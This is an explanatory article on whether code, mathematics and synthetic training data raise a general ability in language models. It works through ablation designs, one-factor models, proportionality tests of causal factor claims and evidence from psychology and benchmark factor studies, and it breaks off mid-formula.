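# Do code, mathematics and synthetic training data raise general ability in language models, or only related skills?

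## Training data, benchmark scores and the idea of one general ability

Large language models learn by predicting text that their developers choose. Most of it comes from the web, but developers usually add code and mathematics, and many also add text written by other models. To judge these choices, they test the finished model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so some researchers suspect that the scores mostly reflect one general ability. If they are right, better training data should raise that ability, and all the scores should rise with it.

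Experimental results are often less clear. *To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared two small models, one trained on text alone and the other on the same amount of data with a quarter of the text replaced by code. The model with code scored 3.4% higher (in relative terms) on natural-language reasoning and 3.4% lower on factual knowledge. It also scored above zero on programming, where the text-only model scored zero. General ability may have risen slightly while the model learned fewer facts, or it may have stayed the same while the model just learned what code teaches and missed what the replaced text would have taught. Averaging the scores doesn't help much, because the result depends on how many programming tests are included.

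### What goes into a model

Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training. The developer splits the training data into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks), and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so it is close to zero when that probability is near 1 and grows as the probability falls. After each batch, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside it, to lower the loss. Pretraining runs often use tens of trillions of tokens.

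This procedure does not use benchmarks. A model's abilities at the end of pretraining come from what it had to learn to predict its particular training data. Developers therefore care about the pretraining mixture, which is the proportions of web text, code, mathematics and other sources in the data. If code makes up 12% of the tokens, then 12% of the predictions used to adjust the model are predictions of code.

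*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) collects the published shares for four training-data mixtures. One is C4, a cleaned web corpus that researchers often use as a plain-text reference, and the other three come from openly documented model projects.

| Share of tokens (%) | C4 | SmolLM3 | OLMo3 | Marin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
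| Web text | 100.0 | 79.8 | 76.9 | 92.6 |
| Other natural language | 0.0 | 5.2 | 12.6 | 0.0 |
| Code | 0.0 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| Mathematics | 0.0 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 1.3 |

For the three model projects, these figures describe the long first stage of pretraining. Shorter stages usually follow, with a larger share of material that the developers consider high quality. Code can also make up a larger share than it does in these figures. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) puts its usual share at roughly 10% to 30%, and Aryabumi and colleagues note that it rose from 4.5% in Meta's Llama 2 to 17% in Llama 3.

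"Code" in training data covers at least two different kinds of material. Standalone code is executable programs without surrounding explanation, mostly from public repositories. Mixed code and text is documents that alternate between code and explanation, such as notebooks and question-and-answer pages. The mathematics portion contains proofs, derivations and worked problems, so it also includes a lot of ordinary prose. These categories overlap, since source files contain comments in English and web corpora contain some code that the filters missed.

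Synthetic data is training text that a model wrote or rewrote, or that a program generated. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus of about 10.6 trillion tokens whose code portion includes synthetic code reviews, translations from one programming language to another, and educational explanations. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) uses much more abstract data. In its method, a model is trained on at most 20 million tokens of sequences generated by simple programs before it is trained on any ordinary text or code.

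### What the benchmarks ask

The benchmarks that matter for this question are of roughly five kinds.

- Programming: HumanEval and MBPP ask for a short Python function, and the answer counts as correct if the function passes a set of tests.
- Mathematics: GSM8K contains school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic; MATH and OlympiadBench contain much harder, competition-style problems.
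- Factual knowledge: TriviaQA and Natural Questions ask short questions of fact, which a model has to answer from what it absorbed in training.
- Commonsense: HellaSwag describes the start of an everyday scene and offers four continuations, of which one is plausible; PIQA asks how to get simple physical tasks done.
- Language understanding: RACE asks questions about a passage, LAMBADA asks for a final word that only the whole passage gives away, and BLiMP checks whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones.

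Researchers disagree on how to group benchmarks. Yamaguchi and colleagues count HellaSwag as commonsense, while Zhao and colleagues count it as "comprehensive reasoning". Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put it under fluid reasoning, psychologists' term for solving unfamiliar problems. Aryabumi and colleagues put eleven benchmarks under natural-language reasoning, including tests of question answering and of working out what a pronoun refers to, and only two under world knowledge. So when one team reports that code improves reasoning and another reports that it doesn't, they may have used different tests. It's safer to look at the whole effect profile, the changes that one training intervention produces across all the benchmarks.

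### Adding and removing ingredients

An ablation is an experiment in which researchers train models the same way except for one ingredient, which they remove or vary, and then compare the results. Finished models that differ in their data usually also differ in size, design and total training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Ablations require a lot of computing because each variant needs a separate pretraining run. Aryabumi and colleagues, for example, trained 64 models. Most of the evidence therefore comes from models that are small by commercial standards.

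Some ablations measure loss instead of benchmark scores. In *MobileLLM-R1*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025) left out one dataset at a time and recorded how much the loss rose on selected samples of code, mathematics and general knowledge. A rise means the missing dataset had been helping with that kind of material.

How the experimenter counts tokens matters a great deal. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) ran both main designs in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, starting each from 132 billion tokens of text.

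In a fixed-budget design the total stays constant, so more of one source means less of another. At 25% code, the model sees 33 billion tokens of code and 99 billion of text. In an additive design the experimenter adds the new source on top of an unchanged amount of text, and the total grows. If *m* is the share of code, the total is

*N*(total) = *N*(text) / (1 − *m*),

which at 25% code gives 132 / 0.75 = 176 billion tokens, of which 44 billion are code.

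In both designs, a change in scores can have more than one cause. If factual scores fall in a fixed-budget run, the code may have done some harm, but the model also lost 33 billion tokens of text from which it could have learned facts. This second kind of loss, caused by removing text rather than by adding code, is called displacement. The additive design keeps all the text, so a fall in factual scores is harder to blame on missing facts, but a rise could simply reflect a third more training. Petty and colleagues therefore also built text-only datasets with the same totals, so that the mixture of 132 billion text and 44 billion code tokens could be compared fairly with 176 billion tokens of text.

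Even the additive design doesn't separate every effect, because it keeps the amount of text the same but still lowers text's share of the data from 100% to 75%. Petty and colleagues suspect that the lower share may itself do some harm.

With more than two sources of training data, the effect of adding one can also depend on which others are reduced. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) notes that the shares of its three sources sum to one, so a larger share for any of them takes tokens from the others. When Zhao, Fang and colleagues removed standalone code from a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens, they scaled up all the remaining sources in proportion. Suppose a mixture is 20% code and 10% mathematics. Removing the code in this way raises mathematics to 12.5% of the budget. If mathematics scores then improve, the absence of code may have helped, but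 the model also saw a quarter more mathematics. Fixed-budget experiments therefore measure the effect of replacing some data with other data, which is useful to a developer deciding how to use a fixed amount of computing but less useful for learning what code itself does to a model.

Transfer is improvement on tasks of a different kind from the added training data. Adding code leads to transfer if it raises scores on arithmetic or reading comprehension, but not if it raises only programming scores. People who disagree about whether code makes models smarter mostly disagree about how far transfer extends.

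### One ability behind many scores

The idea of a general ability behind test scores is much older than language models. In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolboys' standing in classics, French, English and mathematics with their musical talent and their ability to tell two nearly identical tones apart. He measured agreement by correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Every correlation was positive, ranging from 0.40 between musical talent and telling tones apart to 0.83 between classics and French. Oddly, musical talent correlated more strongly with French (0.57) than with telling tones apart.

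Spearman concluded that dissimilar activities correlate because they all draw, to different degrees, on "some common fundamental Function". Psychologists now call this a general factor, an unobserved quantity inferred from the tendency of people who are good at one test to be good at the others. Spearman also estimated how strongly the score for each activity moved with this factor, a figure now called a loading. After correcting for measurement error, he got 0.99 for classics, 0.86 for mathematics and 0.70 for music.

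In the usual notation, which VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor*, also use, the score on test *i* is

*X*ᵢ = *λ*ᵢ*η* + *ε*ᵢ,

where *η* is the general factor, *λ*ᵢ is the loading of that test, and *ε*ᵢ is everything else that affects the score. The scores are on a common scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a benchmark has a loading of 0.9, a model that stands one unit higher on the general factor should score 0.9 standard deviations higher on it. On a benchmark with a loading of 0.5, the same model should gain only 0.5.

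Spearman thought the general factor left some things unexplained. Latin translation and Latin grammar, for example, had something in common that neither shared with French prose and French dictation. He estimated that about 74% of what the two Latin tests had in common was also common to the two French tests, and that the other 26% was specific to each language.

Researchers apply this to language models by treating models as the pupils and benchmarks as the examinations. The general factor of language models comes from comparing hundreds of models that differ in size, training and much else, and any of these differences could raise all the scores together. Bigger models, for instance, tend to score higher on benchmarks of all kinds. An ablation holds size fixed and changes the data, so the pattern across different models may not reappear when a developer changes one thing about one model.

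A general factor also need not correspond to any single thing inside the pupil or the model. Godfrey Thomson, a contemporary critic of Spearman, showed that tests can correlate positively even if each draws on its own selection from a very large number of small, independent abilities, because the selections overlap.

### How data could reach the scores

A mediator is a variable through which a cause affects an outcome. Exercise lowers blood pressure partly by lowering weight, so weight is a mediator. If general ability is the only mediator between training data and benchmark scores, a causal diagram has an arrow from the data to general ability and an arrow from general ability to each score, with no other path from the data to the scores. More code might, for example, make a model better at keeping track of intermediate results in any task, which would raise every benchmark score by an amount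 that depends on its loading on general ability.

In a diagram without a mediator, arrows run directly from the training data to the separate benchmark scores. For example, code teaches Python syntax, which helps on HumanEval but not on TriviaQA, while an encyclopedia helps on TriviaQA but not on HumanEval. Each of these arrows is a task-specific route, meaning a path from training data to some benchmarks that does not pass through the general factor. The data still teaches a skill or piece of knowledge, but one that only those benchmarks require. Training data can also affect scores by both routes, so that code raises general ability a little and programming ability a lot.

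High correlations between benchmarks cannot distinguish between these diagrams. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt make this point about questionnaires and medical treatments, but it applies directly to benchmarks. The equation above describes how scores are related, but it doesn't specify whether an outside influence must act through *η* or can act on individual scores directly. They call the model "structural" only if every outside influence is assumed to act through *η*, which they consider a strong assumption that researchers often make without noticing. Data can refute this assumption, because it requires an intervention's effects on the scores to be proportional to the loadings, which the proportionality test checks.

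The published positions are only partly comparable, because some concern correlations among existing models and others concern the effects of changing the training data. Ilić and Gignac found a general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor for 156 models. Both results support the view that one general ability lies behind most benchmark scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) summarizes an analysis by Burnell and colleagues that instead divides the scores among several broad, correlated abilities: language modelling, comprehension and reasoning. On training data, Aryabumi and colleagues hold that code is a building block for generalization far beyond programming. Petty and colleagues found that the effect of code depends on the task.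 It improved performance in arithmetic and in tasks with formally structured output, but reduced it in some tasks that depend on linguistic or factual knowledge.

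## What a single general ability predicts about a change in training data

Whether mixed effects like the ones that Petty and colleagues found count against a single general ability depends on how one reads the one-factor equation,

*X*ᵢ = *λ*ᵢ*η* + *ε*ᵢ,

where *η* is general ability and *λ*ᵢ the benchmark's loading. The equation has a descriptive reading and a causal one.

The equation can be read as a description of how scores vary together across many models. If the error terms of different benchmarks are uncorrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.6 imply a correlation of 0.54. Researchers can check such figures against published scores.

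The causal reading, which VanderWeele and Vansteelandt call "structural", adds the claim that anything that affects the scores does so only by changing *η*. Imai (2021) notes in *Causal Inference with Latent Variables* that a good statistical fit doesn't establish this.

### Why effects divided by loadings must be equal

The causal reading implies a prediction that researchers can test without observing *η*. Let *Z* be the pretraining mixture, with value *z* when it includes code and *z*\* when it does not. If the mixture affects scores only through ability, then it makes no difference to any score among models of equal ability. The prediction follows in four steps, where E stands for an average.

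1. Take the average score on benchmark *i* over all models trained on mixture *z*. This average has two stages: first among models of the same ability, then across the abilities that the mixture produces. In symbols, E(*X*ᵢ | *z*) = E[ E(*X*ᵢ | *η*, *z*) | *z* ].
2. At a given ability the mixture makes no difference, so *z* drops out of the inner average, which becomes E(*X*ᵢ | *η*).
3. The error term averages zero at every level of ability, so the inner average is just *λ*ᵢ*η*. Therefore E(*X*ᵢ | *z*) = *λ*ᵢ E(*η* | *z*).
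4. Do the same for *z*\* and subtract. The difference in average scores is E(*X*ᵢ | *z*) − E(*X*ᵢ | *z*\*) = *λ*ᵢ [ E(*η* | *z*) − E(*η* | *z*\*) ].

Write Δᵢ for the effect on benchmark *i* and Δ*η* for the bracket on the right, which is the change in average ability. The bracket is the same for every benchmark, so for any two benchmarks *i* and *j*

Δᵢ / *λ*ᵢ = Δⱼ / *λ*ⱼ = Δ*η*.

This is Theorem 1 of VanderWeele and Vansteelandt, who write it as *λ*ᵢΔⱼ = *λ*ⱼΔᵢ to avoid dividing by zero. If a change in training data affected one benchmark but not another, that would refute the causal reading, provided both benchmarks have nonzero loadings.

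The derivation doesn't require random assignment, so the equality must hold for any variable, including a model's size or year of release. Random assignment matters because it lets the experimenter call Δᵢ an effect of the mixture. Suppose companies that use more code also train for longer. The association between code and scores is then confounded, but under the causal reading the longer training also affects scores only through *η*, so the confounded differences must still be proportional to the loadings.

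The same reasoning applies when code displaces text. In a fixed-budget design, *Z* is the whole exchange of text for code. Under the strict causal reading, removing text should also affect scores only through general ability. If factual scores fall because the model saw less text, the fall therefore still counts in a test of that reading, even though displacement explains it.

The loadings reported so far make the prediction quite narrow. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reports loadings above 0.76 for all ten benchmarks, and a loading on standardized scores can't exceed 1 in a one-factor model. If those loadings apply to the models in an ablation, a change in the training mixture should move all ten scores in the same direction, and the largest effect should be at most about 1.3 times the smallest. These effects are measured in standard deviations among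 the models that supplied the loadings, so a gain of three percentage points is 0.2 units on a benchmark with a standard deviation of 15 points, but 0.6 units on one with a standard deviation of 5. The prediction also assumes that scores rise linearly with ability, which is doubtful when a model is near the bottom or top of a benchmark's scale.

### An example with three benchmarks

Suppose that mathematics, knowledge and programming benchmarks have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 on general ability, and that a developer adds code to the training data. If the code raises general ability by 0.5, the scores should rise by 0.45, 0.40 and 0.30. The observed effects below are invented, but they follow the pattern one might expect if code mostly teaches programming.

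| Benchmark | Loading | Predicted effect | Observed effect | Observed effect ÷ loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Knowledge | 0.8 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.13 |
| Programming | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.50 |

Under the one-factor model, the three numbers in the last column should be equal. Assuming a different rise in ability can't explain why they differ, because it would scale all the predictions by the same factor. Unless the measurements are very noisy, these effects refute the one-factor model as a causal claim.

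It's also useful to know how far off the model is. One way is to find the change in ability that brings the predictions as close as possible to the observed effects, which amounts to projecting the effect profile onto the loadings:

Δ*η* = (0.9 × 0.10 + 0.8 × (−0.10) + 0.6 × 0.90) / (0.9² + 0.8² + 0.6²) = 0.55 / 1.81 ≈ 0.30.

A rise of 0.30 in general ability predicts effects of 0.27 on mathematics, 0.24 on knowledge and 0.18 on programming. The observed effects differ from these predictions by −0.17, −0.34 and 0.72. The squares of the predicted effects add up to 0.167 and those of the observed effects to 0.83, so the rise in general ability accounts for about one fifth of the sum of the squared observed effects.

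That fifth is a descriptive summary rather than an established statistic, and it depends heavily on which benchmarks the experimenter included. For the same trained model, adding a second programming benchmark with the same loading and effect as the first raises the share from 20% to 33%, while adding a second knowledge benchmark instead lowers it to 11%.

Rating scales in medicine have a similar problem. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (2024) examines how common antidepressants affect each item of a 17-item depression scale. The drugs tended to reduce the most common symptoms most. For symptoms that a similar scale might have included, the plausible effects ranged from a large improvement to a moderate worsening. A total score from one list of symptoms or benchmarks can hide a lot of such variation.

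### Two statistical tests

Observed ratios never match exactly, because scores vary from one training run to the next and the loadings are estimates. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt developed two tests of whether the differences are too large to be due to chance.

One test uses loadings estimated from the correlations among three or more benchmarks. The loadings in the example imply correlations of 0.72 between mathematics and knowledge, 0.54 between mathematics and programming, and 0.48 between knowledge and programming. A researcher who knows only these correlations can recover the mathematics loading as √(0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48) = 0.9. The researcher then finds the average scores closest to the observed ones that keep all effects proportional to the loadings. The test statistic is the remaining mismatch, weighted by the noise in the scores.

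If the causal reading is right, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with (*d* − 1)(*p* − 1) degrees of freedom, where *d* is the number of benchmarks and *p* is the number of mixtures. Three benchmarks and two mixtures give 2 degrees of freedom, so chance alone would produce a value above 6 about 5% of the time. If we treat the loadings in the example as known and the errors in the three effects as independent, a standard error of 0.1 for each effect gives a statistic of about 66, which clearly rejects the causal reading. With the same effects and a standard error of 0.5 for each, the statistic is about 2.7, which does not reject it.

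This test can give a wrong result if the loadings are inaccurate. The standard way of estimating them assumes that the error terms of different benchmarks are unrelated, but HumanEval and MBPP both require short Python functions, so their scores probably have more in common than general ability. A researcher who ignores that overlap will misjudge the loadings and may reject the causal reading because of that error alone.

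The other test does not require loadings, but it needs at least three mixtures and two benchmarks. If a change of mixture affects scores only through general ability, each effect is the product of one number for the benchmark and one for the mixture, so the ratio between the effects on two benchmarks must be the same for every mixture. Suppose that adding code raises mathematics by 0.1 and programming by 0.4. If adding mathematical text then raises mathematics by 0.3, it must raise programming by 1.2. With *d* benchmarks and *p* mixtures, the test has (*d* − 1)(*p* − 2) degrees of freedom.

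Ablations that vary only the amount of code can pass the test even if no general ability is involved. For example, code might improve programming four times as much as it improves mathematics, entirely by task-specific routes, with both effects growing in proportion to the amount of code. Mixtures with 0%, 10% and 25% code would then pass the test perfectly because the ratio never changes, even if the loadings imply a ratio below one. Comparing different ingredients is therefore much more informative than comparing different amounts of one.

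VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied both tests to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which asks people to rate five statements from 1 to 7. The scale is a demanding case because a single factor explains the answers well and the paper that introduced it has more than 34,000 citations. For *Z* they used whether a person died within four years. Higher satisfaction on four of the statements went with a 15% to 28% lower risk of death. The fifth, about whether one would change anything if one could live one's life over, had practically no association with death. The test with loadings, on 12,135 people, gave a test statistic of 57.25 with 4 degrees of freedom, which would almost never happen by chance. For the test without loadings, they combined death and earlier exercise into a four-level variable and got 141.73 with 8 degrees of freedom. Evidently, a scale can look one-dimensional in every conventional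 check and still fail these tests.

*Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (Fu and Green, 2025) derives a similar check for randomized experiments, building on work by sociologists in the 1970s. The check compares two estimates of the same relative loading, one from the correlations between measures and one from the treatment effects. In the three-benchmark example, the correlations give programming a loading 0.67 times that of mathematics (0.48 / 0.72), while the treatment effects give it a loading 9 times that of mathematics (0.90 / 0.10). When the two estimates clearly disagree, at least one assumption of the statistical model is wrong.

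### What a rejection leaves open

A failed test doesn't show which assumption is wrong. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt list several possible reasons for a failure: the treatment may affect the scores directly, it may affect both ability and the scores, there may be several related abilities, or there may be no underlying ability at all. If there are several abilities, a version of the theorem still applies, and the effect profile must be a weighted sum of the abilities' loading patterns. This can be tested as long as there are more benchmarks than abilities.

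A failed test doesn't even show whether general ability rose. In the example, suppose that code affects mathematics only through general ability. The mathematics result then implies that ability rose by 0.11, and the direct effects of code are a loss of 0.19 on knowledge and a gain of 0.83 on programming. Suppose instead that code affects knowledge only through general ability. Then ability fell by 0.13, and the direct effects are gains of 0.21 on mathematics and 0.98 on programming. Both accounts reproduce the three total effects exactly, so choosing between them requires outside knowledge about what the data teaches, or more benchmarks and more kinds of intervention.

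Some rejections may be measurement artifacts. Fu and Green warn that a treatment can change how a measure relates to the underlying quantity, as if the experimenter had recorded the control group in miles and the treated group in kilometers. For example, training on code might make a small model better at giving answers in the format the scoring program requires, which would raise its mathematics score without improving its mathematics.

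Transfer can also occur when the gains fail the proportionality test. If adding code raised the mathematics score by 0.10, that would be transfer, whatever happened to the other two scores. The test is for the stronger claim that the gains follow the pattern one general ability would produce.

Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because several different structures can produce proportional effects for one intervention by chance. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt would therefore want to see proportional effects across many treatments and outcomes before treating a factor as a cause. They also note that a widespread treatment can change the factor itself. If most developers began adding a kind of data that raises scores on only two benchmarks, those scores would start to vary together for a new reason, and loadings estimated on older models would no longer apply.

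### Schooling as a precedent

Psychologists have faced the same problem with education. Longer schooling raises intelligence-test scores, but it could do so by raising general intelligence (*g*) or by teaching particular skills. Spearman suspected in 1927 that education mainly affects specific abilities and normally has little influence on *g*.

Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, tested this idea on 1,091 people born in 1936, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at age 11 in a survey of Scottish schoolchildren. At about 70 they took ten tests of memory, reasoning, processing speed and other abilities, including the same test they had taken as children. The researchers fitted three models to the scores, each controlling for ability at 11. In the first, schooling affected the scores only through *g*. The second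 added direct paths from schooling to two individual tests, and the third had only direct paths.

| Routes from schooling to the ten tests | AIC | RMSEA | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through *g* only | 53,515.4 | 0.061 | 0.961 |
| Through *g*, plus direct paths to two tests | 53,506.2 | 0.060 | 0.963 |
| Direct paths to seven tests only | 53,496.3 | 0.061 | 0.966 |

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) weighs a model's fit against its number of free parameters, and lower is better. The model with only direct paths scored 19.1 lower than the through-*g* model and 9.9 lower than the mixed model. RMSEA (lower is better) and CFI (higher is better) measure how well each model reproduces the data without comparing it to the other two, and all three models have almost the same values on these measures. All three describe the data well, so the case for direct paths depends entirely on the differences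 in AIC.

The through-*g* model is the proportionality prediction in another form, since a single path to *g* forces the effects on all ten tests to follow the loadings. Its poorer fit therefore counts against the strict causal reading. It less clearly rules out any effect on *g*, because a model with free direct paths to all ten tests could reproduce any pattern of effects, including one in which *g* rose and some skills changed as well. Stronger evidence against an effect on *g* is that Ritchie and colleagues could drop the direct paths to three tests of short-term and working memory without making the fit significantly worse. Those tests also depend on *g*, so if schooling had raised *g*, something would have had to cancel the gain on all three.

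The ranking of the models stayed the same when the researchers restored the three dropped paths, and also when they removed the extra correlations they had allowed between similar tests. It was much less secure when they adjusted each of the ten scores separately for ability at age 11, because the direct-path model then beat the mixed model by only 1.8 points of AIC.

The study's main weakness is that nobody assigned these people to longer or shorter schooling. Children who did well at 11 tended to stay in school longer, and controlling for a single childhood test only partly corrects for that. Studies of higher education that control for childhood intelligence typically find a gain of about 1 IQ point per year of education. In *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability*, Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed a British cohort and found that the gain fell to 0.4 points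 when they allowed for errors in both the childhood and the adult test.

In the comparison of the three models, this bias may favor the path through *g*, contrary to what a skeptic would expect, because any leftover difference in general ability between people with long and short schooling should raise scores on all ten tests roughly in proportion to their loadings. It could favor direct paths only if the childhood test captured some abilities much better than others, which is possible. The study is also limited because almost sixty years passed between the two rounds of testing, so an early gain in *g* could have faded, and because the participants had scored above the national average as children and varied less than the population.

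Later evidence mostly supports the same conclusion. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob's meta-analysis, *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence*, combined 142 estimates from studies with more than 600,000 participants and found gains of about 1 to 5 IQ points per additional year of education, in every broad category of ability. Breadth alone doesn't show that *g* increased, because the theorem also requires the gains to be proportional. In their 2020 review, *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, Lövdén and colleagues report that studies comparing the two accounts have generally favored effects on narrower abilities.

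They add that how to interpret this result depends on what *g* is. If *g* is a single cause of many abilities, the evidence suggests that education doesn't act on it directly. A rival account, called mutualism, holds that abilities correlate without such a cause because they help each other grow. For example, a larger vocabulary makes reasoning easier, and better reasoning makes new words easier to learn. Education could then improve many abilities by first improving a few, and we shouldn't expect it to affect *g* directly.

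The Flynn effect, the rise in intelligence-test scores across generations, provides a newer test. *To g or Not to g* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,187 American twins who took eleven subtests at ages 7 to 15, between 1957 and 1999. A model in which all the gains passed through a general factor gave a rise of 3.1 IQ points per decade. The researchers then added direct effects on one subtest at a time and found that gains on eight of the eleven differed significantly from what the subtests' loadings on the general factor predicted. These differences ranged from 1.1 to 3.3 IQ points per decade. Scores tended to rise more than predicted on subtests such as arranging pictures, and less than predicted on verbal subtests.

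The single-factor model fitted these data poorly by most measures, so the exact sizes of the gains are somewhat uncertain. Still, the results are a useful contrast to the schooling study because they suggest a substantial general gain as well as uneven gains on particular tests. Giangrande and colleagues reject the common inference that gains are "hollow" if they are out of proportion to the tests' loadings on the general factor.

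### Applying the test to pretraining

No published study appears to have applied the proportionality test to a pretraining ablation. Work on factors in benchmark scores, including the analyses that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* discusses, compares existing models, while ablation studies report effects on benchmarks without relating them to factor loadings. This gap is surprising because language models suit the test better than people do. A developer can decide exactly what each model learns from, so a model's ability doesn't affect how much code it is trained on, whereas more able children choose more schooling.

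The nearest precedent is *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), which used results from 102 models to estimate properties of individual test questions, then used those estimates to score six other models at successive points in their pretraining. The 102 excluded close relatives of the six. The researchers also found that assuming a single dimension of ability across all six benchmarks worked worse than treating each benchmark separately. But points along one training run differ mainly in how much data the model has seen, so these results don't show what happens when the data mixture changes.

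A proper test would need loadings estimated from a separate set of models. Ablation models are too few and too similar to give reliable loadings, and the change in training data would affect the correlations between their benchmark scores. The separate models should also resemble those in the experiment, because loadings from large commercial systems with extensive post-training may not apply to a small model that has only been pretrained.

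The experimenter would also have to train several models on each mixture, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting values of the parameters, among other things. Suppose that scores on each benchmark vary independently by 0.2 standard deviations between such runs. With one run per mixture, each effect has a standard error of 0.28, which is small enough to detect a programming gain of 0.90. The experimenter would need about sixteen runs of each mixture to show that the mathematics and knowledge effects in the example, 0.10 and −0.10, are out of proportion to each other.

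Adding benchmarks reduces the number of training runs needed. With four mathematics and four knowledge benchmarks whose random errors are independent, four runs of each mixture would be enough. Fu and Green analyze this trade-off for surveys, where an additional question can cost as much as a hundred additional respondents, and find extra measures especially worthwhile when each one is unreliable. The case for extra measures is even stronger in pretraining, because testing a finished model usually costs far less than training another.

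Using many benchmarks of each kind also makes the results easier to interpret. A larger gain than predicted on HumanEval alone may be due to some quirk of HumanEval, but larger gains than predicted on six programming benchmarks with different formats and languages would make it much more plausible that training on code improves programming directly, rather than only through general ability. Large-sample formulas are unreliable with so few runs, so the experimenter would probably have to set the threshold for rejection by simulation.

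## The case that one general ability underlies benchmark scores

Without a proportionality test of pretraining data, the case for one general ability rests on comparisons of finished models, but it is still strong. Models that do well at competition mathematics also tend to do well at programming and graduate-level science, and a single score for each model can predict a good deal about results that weren't used to calculate it.

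### Factor studies of released models

Ilić and Gignac took their scores in March 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and benchmark results. Many of the 3,862 models there were slight variations on one another, so Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They picked 12 tests to represent four abilities that psychologists distinguish in people: fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading, and knowledge of particular fields. Nine of the 12 used questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects.

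Every pair of tests correlated positively, and the mean correlation was 0.73. Among people, the mean is usually 0.45 to 0.50. Part of the gap probably comes from measurement, because models don't get tired and can answer thousands of questions, which makes their scores more reliable. But the mean was still 0.63 among the six shortest tests, which had 52 questions or fewer.

Even so, a pure one-factor model fit these scores poorly. Its Tucker-Lewis index, a measure of fit, was 0.814, below the 0.95 that Ilić and Gignac treated as the lowest acceptable value. In a one-factor model, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on the factor, so splitting any four tests into two pairs and multiplying the pairs' correlations should give the same result for every split. HellaSwag correlates at 0.95 with WinoGrande, which asks models to complete ambiguous sentences, and GSM8K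 correlates at 0.80 with a set of algebra, statistics and econometrics questions, which gives a product of 0.76. Pairing HellaSwag with GSM8K (0.58) and WinoGrande with the algebra set (0.73) gives 0.42. The two everyday-language tests evidently have something in common that they don't share with the two mathematical ones.

The model that Ilić and Gignac had planned, with four broad abilities under a general one, did no better, producing negative variances, which are impossible. The version that fit (0.977 on the same index) has a general factor behind all 12 tests, a narrower factor behind the reading and knowledge tests, and extra correlations for three pairs of very similar tests. Its loadings on the general factor range from 0.64 to 0.96, with the algebra set highest. The general factor accounts for 65.6% of the variance in test scores, which is the average of the 12 squared loadings.

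The researchers settled on this version after others had failed, so its good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. Still, the general factor is hard to dismiss. It accounts for about 94% of the variance in the total of the 12 scores, because each narrower influence affects only a few of the tests. A one-factor model can therefore be clearly wrong about individual pairs of tests even when the total score ranks the language models well.

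The benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* are harder and more varied. Its factor analysis used scores for 156 models from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. To decide how many factors to keep, the researchers used parallel analysis, which compares the patterns in the real scores with those in random data. Only one factor was stronger than its counterpart in the random data, and it accounted for 75% of the variance.

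GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has the highest loading (0.943), followed by two programming benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (0.926) and SciCode (0.922). A benchmark of multi-turn conversations in which the model has to use tools has a loading of 0.818, and the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam have the lowest, 0.768. The high loadings of the programming benchmarks suggest that programming is not largely a skill of its own, since one would then expect their loadings to be among the lowest.

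In the same paper, the researchers also gave ten models a set of tests adapted from human neuropsychology. The overall score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. But one of the tests, a picture version of Raven's matrices in which the model has to complete a visual pattern, correlated with that average at only 0.09. Ten models is a very small sample, but the low correlation is a reason for caution. The general factor may look stronger than it is because developers and testers tend to choose similar kinds of benchmark.

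Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, then checked how similarly each pair of benchmarks ranked the models tested on both. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. So models' ranking on a mathematics benchmark predicts their ranking on a coding benchmark nearly as well as it predicts their ranking on another mathematics benchmark. Some pairs of benchmarks had only a handful of models in common, which makes the individual correlations unreliable, but the medians are more reliable.

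### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

If scores agree this well, it makes sense to summarize them. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single number, using a method from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*)),

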